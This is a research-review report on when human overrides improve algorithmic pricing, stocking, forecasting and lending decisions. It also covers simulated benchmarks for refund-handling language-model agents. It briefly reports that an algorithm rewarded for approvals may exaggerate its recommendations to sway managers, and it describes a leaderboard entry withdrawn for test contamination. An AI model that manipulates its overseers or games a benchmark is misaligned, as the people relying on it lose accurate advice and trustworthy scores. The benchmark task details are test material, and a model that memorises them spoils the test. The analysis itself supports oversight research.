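For each salesperson, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model that predicts the margin that person would usually charge, given the cost of the metal, the size of the order, the customer and other recorded facts. They trained it only on the margins the salesperson charged, not on whether customers accepted. The model can outperform the salesperson because it is more consistent, even though it has less information and repeats any habitual mistake.

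Consistent pricing can matter a lot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the chance that a customer accepts falls steadily as the margin rises, from 75% at $10 to 50% at $20 and 25% at $30. A salesperson who always asks for a $20 margin earns an average of $10 per quote. One who switches between $10 and $30 without reason also asks for $20 on average, but earns only $7.50. A model of the second salesperson's pricing would set the margin at $20 every time and so earn $10 per quote. If the salesperson instead always asked for $10, the model would also set the margin at $10 and gain nothing.

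The experiment ran for eight business days and covered more than 2,000 quotes, with over 4,000 separate items. The retailer's software showed salespeople the model's price on randomly chosen quotes, and they could accept, adjust or ignore it. Profit per item was $10.95 (11%) higher on the quotes with a recommendation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer found that the recommendation moved salespeople's offers towards the model's price, and that this affected how customers responded.

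The retailer gained more than $26,000 over the eight days. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer extrapolate this to over $1.4 million a year, but eight days is a short period for an annual estimate, particularly as the salespeople may have given the tool more attention because it was new. The measured gain could also be too small, because the experiment assigned recommendations by quote and salespeople could have applied what they learned from them to quotes that had none.

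In this experiment a person set every final price. It therefore measures the value of advice, not of automation. The evidence about automation, and the finding that people do better on unusual quotes, come from a separate analysis that estimated how likely customers were to accept different prices and then calculated what each policy would have earned:

| Who sets the price | Expected profit compared with salespeople alone |
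|---|---|
| The model, for every quote | +4.9% |
| The model or the salesperson, as software decides for each quote | +7.8% |

In the second policy, another program uses the features of the quote and the customer to predict whether the salesperson's price or the model's will earn more. It tends to give the salesperson the complicated quotes, such as those with many items or metal that needs processing. This is learning to defer applied to pricing. Mixed pricing earns only about 2.8% more than full automation, and that gain has to cover the salespeople's time on the quotes they keep.

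The 11% is a measured difference between randomly chosen quotes, but the 4.9% depends on a model of how customers would have responded to prices they were never offered, so comparing the two doesn't show that advice works better than automation. If the model misjudges how customers react to higher prices, the ranking of the policies could change. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer would have preferred to test automatic prices with salespeople watching for extreme cases, but the possible effect on the business was too large.

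The features that make an order worth sending to a person are easy to observe. A retailer can tell that an order has twelve items or needs custom cutting before anyone prices it, and can send it to a person on that basis. Letting salespeople choose their own cases is less reliable. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer mention earlier research on sales forecasts in which large adjustments to a statistical forecast improved it and small ones did not, perhaps because people were right about the exceptions but also adjusted forecasts that needed no change.

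### Managers who watch the stock, and managers who act late

Managers can make poor overrides because they are pursuing a different goal from the algorithm. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines this at the fashion chain Zara, where a system recommended clearance prices intended to raise revenue and managers decided whether to use them. They followed its advice more often when it expected a product to sell out before the end of the sale, which suggests that they were watching stock and sales more closely than revenue. After Zara drew their attention to revenue, they followed the advice more often and revenue rose.

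This may apply to Zalando as well. The category managers' discounts increased sales and revenue in both experiments, but at a loss in the first, as one would expect from people who judge themselves by how well goods sell. Managers who see unsold stock all day and profit once a quarter will tend to set prices that clear stock. A shop that sees many overrides of its pricing agent should therefore check what its managers' screens and bonuses emphasise before deciding that the managers have poor judgement.

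Timing also matters in hotel pricing, because a hotel can't sell a room for a night that has passed. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies hotels where an algorithm recommends prices and a manager must act on them. According to Huelden and colleagues' summary, human decisions are slow and costly, and the private information that managers have, or believe they have, doesn't necessarily lead to better prices than the recommended ones. Because the study uses ordinary business records rather than random assignment, it is weaker evidence than the Zalando trials about the effects of managers' decisions.

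When prices change every few days, waiting for a manager's approval can lose more money than the manager's better judgement earns. In a hypothetical example, a hotel sells ten rooms a day at $100. A trade fair makes $120 the right price, but the manager takes three days to approve the change, so the hotel loses $600. If the manager usually improves the algorithm's price by $2 a room, the hotel needs to sell another 300 rooms, or 30 days' worth, to earn that back.

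Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner argue that if managers find it a nuisance to change prices, an algorithm designed to influence them may distort its recommendations. Suppose the current price is $100, the best price is $104, and the manager would ignore a $4 change but act on a $10 one. A recommendation of $104 would leave the price $4 too low, while an exaggerated recommendation of $110 would leave it $6 too high. An automatic system would charge $104. Firms that reward an agent for getting its proposals approved should watch for similar exaggeration.

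### What an algorithm learns from overrides

Many pricing algorithms learn from sales, so overriding a price also changes the data they learn from. Cohen and three co-authors study this in a theoretical model. According to a summary by CRA, Cohen's consulting firm (*Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing*, 2026), a manager and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's for the algorithm to learn from it, and is not so biased that it does more harm than good.

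The benefit comes from variation in prices. An algorithm that has always charged $40 for a kettle has no data on how many people would buy it at $34. A manager who lowers the price to $34 for a week provides that data, even if the shop loses money that week. CRA reports that early overrides help mainly in this way, and that later ones are most valuable when they correct the algorithm's errors. This would suggest welcoming overrides in a new pricing agent's first months and being more selective afterwards. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, and a model can't measure how biased a particular shop's managers are.

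Overrides can also teach the algorithm something false, even when the manager is right. Suppose that kettle sales on busy and quiet days depend on the price as follows:

| | Sold at $40 | Sold at $34 |
|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 20 | 26 |
| Quiet day | 8 | 12 |

If a kettle costs the shop $20, the best price is $40 on busy days and $34 on quiet ones. The algorithm recommends $40 every day, and a sensible manager keeps that price on busy days and cuts it to $34 on the others. The shop then sells 20 kettles a day at $40 and 12 a day at $34. An algorithm using these sales records without data on which days were busy will predict that a higher price attracts more customers.

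*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, a paper on holiday-rental prices, puts the process into a formula. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes the price that guests finally see as

**the algorithm's price with probability p(x), or the person's own price with probability 1 − p(x)**

where x stands for the circumstances, such as the date and how full the calendar is. (This p is the chance of acceptance, not the error rate used earlier.) If p(x) is always 1, the person has delegated everything. If it is always 0, the algorithm sees only prices that a person chose. The kettle example goes wrong because p depends on how busy the shop is, and the algorithm's x does not include it. The most direct remedy is to record what the manager knew, for instance by asking for a reason with each override.

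In the rental system, it can also be unclear which part of a price an override corrects. The system multiplies three numbers: the going rate at competing properties, a factor that a language model sets each month from guest reviews and location, and a factor for the particular night. A going rate of $120, a factor of 1.10 for good reviews and a factor of 0.90 for a quiet Tuesday give $118.80. If the owner cuts this to $100 because the reviews are out of date, the system may wrongly lower its factor for Tuesdays, since the nightly factor is the one it keeps experimenting with.

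A shop can also ignore a few overrides at random, as Zalando did. In the kettle example, leaving the price at $40 on one quiet day costs $8 of profit, but it provides data showing that sales are poor because the day is quiet, not because the price is low. Such exceptions are even more important when a manager must approve each price change than when the manager can override prices. If the manager rejects a price, the old one stays, so the shop collects no data on what the rejected price would have earned.

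### Overrides and competition

The experiments at Zalando and the metals retailer tested what is best for one firm while its rivals carry on as before. If rivals use pricing algorithms too, a person's right to override can change the whole market. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this in a laboratory where 300 people played the part of firms for real money.

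Two firms with no costs sell an identical product to 60 simulated customers. Each firm sets a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Customers pay at most 4 and all buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices match. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A firm that drops to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180. The same two people play each other throughout a game, which has a 95% chance of continuing after each round. Each person plays five games, each against someone new.

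The algorithm in the experiment had learned to keep prices high by playing against copies of itself. It charges 4 in the first round and continues to do so as long as both firms charge 4. If the rival undercuts it, it charges 1 in the next round, and it returns to 4 after both firms have charged 1. Undercutting it therefore earns the rival 180 in one round and 30 in the next, a total of 210, compared with 240 for staying at 4 in both. The participants had practised against the algorithm and knew how well it had done in an earlier experiment.

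One group of 100 set all prices themselves. The second group could hand their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, but could not intervene during it. The third could have the algorithm recommend a price each round and could override its recommendations. The table gives the average price customers paid, which was the lower of the two prices.

| | Share of people using the algorithm | First game | Last game |
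|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Full delegation | 53% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendation with a right to override | 82% | 2.1 | 2.2 |

People were much more willing to use the algorithm when it only recommended prices and they could override it, but this group had the lowest prices. When both firms fully delegated, the price was always 4. After the first game, though, both firms did so in only about a quarter of the pairs in the full-delegation group, because many participants preferred to set prices themselves. In the recommendation group, both firms used the algorithm in 62% to 72% of the pairs, but participants overrode it often enough to trigger its punishments, followed its price down to 1, and then failed to follow it back up to 4.

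Firms earned the least when people could override recommended prices. Each firm's profit is roughly 30 times the average price, so in the last game it was about 94 per round when people set prices on their own, 82 with full delegation and 67 with recommendations. The overrides also lowered prices for customers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, a theoretical study of markets that mix AI agents with people who set prices by simple rules, finds that even one person who prices manually can be enough to bring high prices down.

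This result doesn't show that human involvement generally makes markets more competitive. By the last game, the people without an algorithm had learned to keep prices higher than either of the other groups. The override lowered prices because it interfered with a strategy that works only if both sides stick to it. Real markets also have more than two sellers and products that differ, and most pricing managers don't have an algorithm they know is good at keeping prices up.

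This result complicates the use of profit to judge a pricing gate. In Zalando's first experiment, blocking the managers' discounts raised profit, but it also raised the prices customers faced by about 30%. A retailer that measures only its own profit over two weeks will count that as a success, and won't see what happens if its rivals notice the higher prices and stop discounting too.

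## Field studies of people overriding stock, order and lending decisions

Zalando's software could partly predict which price overrides would make money. A product's age offers a similar clue about stock overrides. In a year-long experiment at a car-parts retailer, buyers who overrode an algorithm raised profit on new parts and lowered it on old ones. The usual explanation, also given in research on reorders and loans, is that people improve automated decisions when they have private information, meaning relevant facts missing from the system's data. This is plausible, but few of the studies can rule out simpler explanations.

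### Which car parts to keep in stock

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested how buyers' overrides of an algorithm affected profit at a car-parts retailer. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the setting. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and stock in this industry turns over only about once a year. A customer whose car won't run will go elsewhere rather than wait for a part. The retailer's algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to forecast demand for each part in each store, and it flagged weak sellers for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

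In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 parts, a retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range, but raised it by more than 23% for parts new to the market.

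A retailer with these results should allow overrides only on new parts. Suppose new parts would earn a tenth of total profit under the algorithm alone (an invented share). Overrides would then add about 2.3% to total profit through new parts and subtract about 8.1% through the others. The restriction would keep the 2.3% gain, avoid the 8.1% loss, and leave buyers with far fewer parts to consider.

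Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did better on new parts because of what they heard from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts from the original manufacturer. The retailer therefore has almost no sales record for a new part, but the manufacturer already knows how many the dealers are buying. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers constantly share this kind of information. For an older part, the retailer's own sales record shows most of what a supplier could tell the buyer.

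The same pattern could arise without any private information. The algorithm only flagged parts for removal, so an override always meant keeping a part. A buyer who kept every flagged part would also do well on new parts, whose sales tend to grow, and badly on declining ones. The randomisation shows how the overrides affected profit, but not why. One way to find out would be to compare the buyers with a fixed rule, such as never removing a part in its first two years. If the rule were as profitable, the retailer could use it and save the buyers' time.

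Choi, Forker and colleagues also studied stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer and summarise their results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Managers there overrode the model on 48% of decisions in one product category. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38% of all decisions, so only about one override in five was justified. Choi and colleagues emphasise that managers overrode the model more often for new parts, where their judgement was more valuable, but the difference is small. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, so if managers overrode 48% of decisions on the older parts, they would override about 50% on the new ones.

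Some of those overrides reflected pressure from store owners. Only 7% of overrides in company-owned stores reduced what the store stocked, compared with 37% in independent stores, whose owners were more careful with cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. Managers' decisions were also worse in the independent stores.

### Reorders, and what counts as an improvement

Changes to orders are harder to judge, because whether a change is an improvement depends on the measure. Suppose a shop earns $4 on each tray of salad it sells and loses $1 on each it throws away, and daily demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 trays. The system forecasts 100 and orders 100. A manager raises both figures to 120.

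| | System: 100 trays | Manager: 120 trays |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 13 trays | 20 trays |
| Days when customers find none left | 1 in 3 | None |
| Average waste per day | 7 trays | 20 trays |
| Average profit per day | $367 | $380 |

The manager's change makes the forecast less accurate and nearly triples the waste, but it prevents stock-outs and earns $13 more a day. If the salad earned $1 a tray and cost $4 to throw away, the same change would lose money.

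The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle, But Grocers Battle Cultural Overrides* covers a May 2026 report on food waste, which found that store managers override AI orders to avoid empty shelves and so limit how much waste the systems prevent. The finding concerns waste and doesn't show that the overrides reduced profit. Managers may still order too much, because customers complain to them about empty shelves and nobody complains about discarded food.

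Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced recommended orders in some of its stores and left the others unchanged. The recommendations led stores to reorder earlier and in smaller amounts. Service levels, which measure how well the stock meets demand, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory or harm to sales or revenue. Managers also spent less time on ordering each day. The study compared advice with no advice, so it didn't measure whether the managers' own changes to the advice helped.

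*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines one kind of manager override that tends to cause stock-outs. If a shop sells all ten of its loaves by noon, its records show sales of ten, even if sixteen customers wanted one. A manager who overlooks the missing six may think the system's next order is too large and cut it. The paper calls this censorship bias. Its analysis suggests that blocking only the reductions prone to this bias would prevent stock-outs with a reasonable increase in inventory. This estimate is calculated from past data, but a shop could test the idea at little expense by rejecting cuts to orders for any product that sold out in the past week.

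Managers also change when orders go out. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, they constantly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. An approval gate would make postponing even easier. The coffee filters have three days to spare, so a manager who likes to wait until the shelf looks empty would cause a stock-out without rejecting any orders.

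Some changes that managers make to order timing are sensible. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues examined 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The pattern suggested that they were allowing for the work of handling deliveries in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the system ignored.

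Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the system's orders automatically. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average stock. The managers had understood a cost that the designers left out, but once the system included that cost, managers no longer had to correct each order. The study measured workload and days of inventory, so any gain in profit is unknown.

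### Adjustments to demand forecasts

Planners often change the forecast behind an order instead of the order itself. These changes are easier to study because the system's original forecast stays on record, so researchers can compare both versions with later sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, made this comparison for about 66,000 forecasts at three manufacturers and a retailer. Planners at the manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of monthly forecasts, while planners at the retailer adjusted 8% to 14% of weekly forecasts.

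| Adjustment | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | In the right direction: small / large adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 55% / 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 63% / 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 36% / 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 77% / 82% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the average error. Upward adjustments doubled the errors at the retailer, where planners who raised a forecast slightly did worse than chance. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the average, which suggests that a minority of them were very large mistakes.

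Planners who adjust a forecast in the wrong direction might only be wrong about the timing, for example if a promotion starts a month late. Fildes and colleagues checked this by looking at the adjustments that followed. At the manufacturers, 43% of upward adjustments that came straight after one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction. Bad timing should have produced far fewer repeated mistakes. Optimism seems a better explanation, especially as the forecasting meetings included people from sales and marketing.

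In the published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes and colleagues conclude that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often reduced accuracy. A shop could therefore skip small changes. If the system proposes 500 boxes of filters and the buyer wants 520, the change is probably not worth the buyer's time.

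The study may be somewhat too kind to downward adjustments, however. It measures errors as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high has no upper limit. Low forecasts can also make themselves come true. If a planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 80 and the shop then stocks only 80, it can't sell more than 80, and the cut looks accurate even if 100 customers came. The adjustments that did best on forecast error in this study are therefore the same kind that cause stock-outs in the supermarket research. (The figures on direction don't depend on the percentage measure, but hidden demand can distort them too.)

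The retailer's planners were also adjusting forecasts from a weak system. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the system's forecasts or the planners' final versions. A good modern forecast would be harder to improve on, so the gains from downward adjustments might be smaller today.

### Car loans: people against a machine

Loans resemble refunds more than car parts do, because the firm pays out money based on someone's application. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large randomised experiment at an American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. An underwriter decides whether to offer a loan and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to a human underwriter or to a machine that made the whole decision without a person. About two million applications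 led to 140,000 loans.

The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, but their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 6.8%. The machine's advantage was just as large among completed loans, so the result can't be explained by the researchers having to estimate part of the profit on loans that were still running.

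The experiment compares loans the lender made, not all the applications it received. If the machine had turned down more applicants, its loans could have earned more on average and less in total. But the two sides had roughly equal numbers of loans, so a higher rejection rate is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Part of the human underwriters' shortfall seems to come from their incentives. Dealers offer each loan to several lenders, so underwriters are tempted to offer low interest rates to win the business. The lender restricted loans to risky borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value, which is $12,500 for a $10,000 car. Just below this limit, human underwriters approved riskier borrowers at lower rates, and the machine's profit advantage was 7.5 percentage points, nearly three times its overall advantage. A shop that lets clerks pay refunds up to $50 without a manager's approval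 may likewise find many refunds of $49, if clerks want to please customers or avoid paperwork.

According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. At the metals retailer, by contrast, salespeople did better on complicated quotes. The difference may be that a salesperson can phone a customer about an unusual order, while an underwriter with a difficult loan application mostly has more figures to weigh.

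Jansen and colleagues define complexity as the expected size of the error in predicting whether a borrower will default. An agent that escalates when it is uncertain would send people similarly complex cases, which is a good reason to also estimate the person's likely error, as Raghu and colleagues recommend.

The machine's advantage may also depend on stable conditions. Khoei compares loans just above and below the credit scores at which lenders tend to switch from people to automated underwriting. Automated underwriting did better than people before the COVID-19 pandemic but worse after it began. Past records probably predicted repayment poorly once jobs and incomes had changed suddenly. A shop might therefore keep some experienced buyers even if its agent outperforms them in an ordinary year.

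### Trade credit: a machine with more human discretion

A second lending experiment found that people improved on a machine's advice. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to a service that scored each customer's credit risk and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the service gave a random half of them a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and encouraged them to use it if they had private information. The suppliers didn't know they were in an experiment.

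Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more than for suppliers without the slider, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. Their customers' average credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose 2 to 3 points more.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others when the customer was a public company or a private one that used social media. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made payment worse.

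Costello and colleagues also report that orders rose by 68% more among suppliers with the slider. They suggest that suppliers accepted riskier customers to win sales. The size of this increase is doubtful. Larger orders normally mean larger debts, yet total credit did not change, and the order data came mainly from customers' projections. Costello also sat on the credit service's advisory board, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

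The two experiments seem to disagree about human judgement, but they tested different things:

| | Car loans | Trade credit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A person alone or a machine alone | A machine's advice with more or less human discretion |
| Random assignment | By application | By supplier |
| What the person knew | Mostly the application file | Often the customer, through regular dealings |
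| Main outcome | Profit and default over several years | Late payment over two months |
| Result | Machine better by 10.2% in profit | More discretion better by 13% in late payment |

A person who makes worse decisions than a machine when working alone can still improve the machine's decisions by correcting a few of them. The trade-credit experiment also didn't test full automation, because suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit. The difference between what underwriters and suppliers know probably matters most. A car-loan underwriter usually sees a stranger's application and has little to add to it, while a supplier may have visited the customer's premises or heard about its next large order.

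A late payment in the trade-credit study could be a bill only a few days overdue, and two months is too short to reveal many serious losses. Raising a struggling customer's credit limit may look like a good decision after two months and still lose the supplier money later.

Research on small-business loans fits the same explanation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a financial technology company whose loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on more soft information, such as impressions that don't fit into a form, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

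### Testing the private-information explanation

To show that private information is the reason, a study has to establish that the person knew something the system didn't and overrode it because of that knowledge. It also has to compare the result with what the system's decision would have produced in similar cases. The car-parts experiment made this comparison well but inferred from interviews what people knew. The forecasting study could make the comparison because it had both forecasts, but it treated larger adjustments as a sign that the planner had more reliable information, and an overconfident planner would make large adjustments too.

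Costello and colleagues have the most direct evidence that suppliers used knowledge of their customers when they changed credit limits. Suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most. Different suppliers also changed the same customer's limit by very different amounts, so they were probably not all reacting to the same public news. Careless guesses would vary just as widely, but they wouldn't reduce late payments.

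Even here, late payments to the supplier could have fallen without the supplier knowing anything special, because a customer who has just received a larger credit limit has a reason to pay that supplier first. The rise in credit scores from an outside agency is evidence against this explanation, though not conclusively. It would help to know whether the customers also began to pay their other suppliers on time.

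People might also add value by thinking harder about the same facts. Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, tested this with loan officers who received AI recommendations. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). If the officers had the same information either way, the improvement came from closer attention. A shop might get a similar benefit by changing its instructions to reviewers before looking for reviewers with special knowledge.

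People who have private information also don't always use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. The judges can see the defendant in court, and the algorithm can't. Yet when they overrode the recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance.

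If a judge denies someone bail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Loans and refunds have the same problem. For example, a shop that refuses a refund often never learns whether the claim was honest. Records that include only approved cases can therefore make a strict reviewer look better than they are. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to deal with this.

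A shop could test its own buyers more simply by recording why they override the agent and ignoring some of those overrides at random, as with prices. Suppose overrides that cite a specific fact, such as a supplier's warning of a shortage, save $30 each, and those that cite only experience lose $10. The shop could then accept only the first kind. It could also give the agent the supplier's warning and have the agent recalculate the order, which would use the buyer's knowledge without relying on the buyer's arithmetic.

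### What changes with a language-model agent

The systems in these studies were mostly statistical tools that produce a number for a known product or borrower. Their errors are typically wrong amounts, such as an order for 600 boxes instead of 500. An agent built on a language model can also misread a message, order from the wrong supplier or invent a discount, and agents in trial shops have placed some very odd stock orders. A buyer needs no private information to reject an order for something the shop doesn't sell. The field studies therefore probably understate how useful an attentive person is for catching these errors.

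People may also treat the two kinds of system differently. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations, while users of Claude Code reject about 3% of its requests to run a single action. The buyers were experts who thought they knew better, and the programmers mostly wanted to get on with their work. If a shop's buyers constantly override the stock agent, the shop should check whether they are rejecting good proposals. If they approve nearly everything, it should test how many bad ones they catch.

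Language models can also use some information that used to be private. A forecast built on sales figures can't account for a supplier's email about a coming shortage, but a language-model agent with access to the inbox can. The trade-credit results also suggest this, since human discretion stopped helping where customers had a social media presence. The buyer would still have an advantage when information comes from conversations that nobody writes down.

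A clerk who approves refunds is in much the same position as the car-loan underwriter. The clerk sees the customer's message, the order and the delivery record, but the agent can see them too. The warehouse worker who opens the returned box is most likely to know more, such as that it contains the wrong item. Requiring the clerk's approval can catch the agent's mistakes, but it adds little information unless the clerk can ask the warehouse.

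Buyers have more to contribute to reorders, especially of new products, where the car-parts experiment found the largest benefit. They can contribute without approving every order. One suggestion for the car-parts retailer is to have buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm then divide the inventory among the stores.

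## Simulated tests of agents that issue refunds and run shops

A language-model agent that handles refunds or runs a shop has to understand customers, follow a policy and use several tools in the right order. Researchers test this mainly in simulation, where mistakes do no real harm. Good agents now complete about nine in ten simulated retail requests, but the published scores rarely show what went wrong in the rest. Whether a person's approval would have helped depends largely on what went wrong.

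### One return, from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 about airline bookings.

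In one retail task, customer Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. If Davis can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. A successful agent finds her order, looks up the cheaper beds and chairs, and works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It tells her both figures, asks her to confirm, and calls the return tool with the right order, item and credit card.

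Software then compares the database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64 scores 0, the same as one that returns the office chair by mistake. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the policy but still scores 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

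The confirmation in this task comes from the customer, so it is not a sign-off by the shop. Davis would presumably also confirm a refund she wasn't owed.

Later versions make the customers more varied. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, as in a call to technical support. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personas in 218 tasks.

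### Eight successes in a row

A shop's agent gets the same kind of request again and again, so Yao and colleagues also measure how consistently it succeeds. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. They run each task n times, count the successes (c), and calculate

**pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If three of four attempts at a task succeed, three of the six possible pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 50%. Programmers often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can test several versions and keep the one that works, but a shop can't send three refunds and keep the right one.

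If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each task, and each attempt were independent, it would complete a task eight times in a row about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This measure, pass^8, is higher for the same average success rate when some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other ten also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of retail attempts. If the tasks had been equally difficult, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but the measured figure was just under 25%.

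If an agent always fails at the same ten tasks, the shop can send those to a person and automate the rest. If its failures are scattered at random, no rule can pick them out, and the shop faces Deming's all-or-nothing choice again. Both agents have about a 43% chance of handling eight randomly picked requests without a failure, so pass^8 does not predict how eight different customers will fare.

Newer models also tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, for a test of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 67% of single attempts and completed 58% of tasks on all three attempts. If all tasks were equally difficult, the second figure would have been 30%. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on single attempts (68%) but completed only 53% of tasks all three times, so a shop that compared only single-attempt rates might choose the less consistent model.

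Consistency is also of little use without accuracy. In *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32% accuracy has more reproducible outcomes than one with 81% accuracy.

### Scores in 2026, and faults in the tests

GPT-4o scored highest in the original paper, with 61% on retail tasks and 35% on airline tasks. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, which collects published results, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first on retail tasks with 91.9% as of August 20, 2026. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Meta's Muse Glimmer at 87.1%, from an October 2026 technical report. Meta ran that test itself, on 110 retail tasks with four runs each. The comparison page *τ²-Bench Airline*, a weaker source, lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.2% on airline tasks.

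Comparing these scores closely is risky. LLM Reference ranks results from the original test and from τ²-bench's telecom tasks in a single list. Steel.dev's *τ-bench* (April 2026) lists Step-3.5-Flash first at 88.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9%, in a setup where GPT-5.2 plays the customer. This gap may come partly from the choice of tasks and simulated customer. Even with an identical setup, a score of 91.9% from one run of 115 tasks has a margin of error of about five points either way.

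Some of the tasks are also faulty. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Princeton now bases its main results on the other 26. In December 2025 it also withdrew one agent's results because the agent's prompts contained examples from the test, according to *TAU-bench Airline*.

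Faults in the retail tasks matter more as scores rise. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail attempts by GPT-4o, they traced four to errors in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected. An agent that scores 91.9% fails about nine of 115 tasks. If four of those nine had a wrong answer key, the agent's real failure rate would be little more than half the published rate.

An agent with a high retail score may also do worse in a shop with unusual rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61% to 57%, which suggests it was relying mostly on common sense. Its airline score, which depends on rules nobody could guess, fell from 33% to 11%. A shop that refuses refunds on opened coffee but allows them on opened tea is more like the airline, because an agent couldn't guess its rules.

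### Failures that cost different amounts

An agent can fail a refund task by paying a refund it should have denied, denying one it should have paid, or never finishing. Suppose an agent fails on 8% of requests for a $60 refund. The table uses the costs from the earlier refund example and assumes that having a clerk finish an incomplete request costs $2.50.

| If every failure is | Cost of each failure | Average cost per request | Can an approval gate on refunds catch it? |
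|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong refund granted | $60 | $4.80 | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
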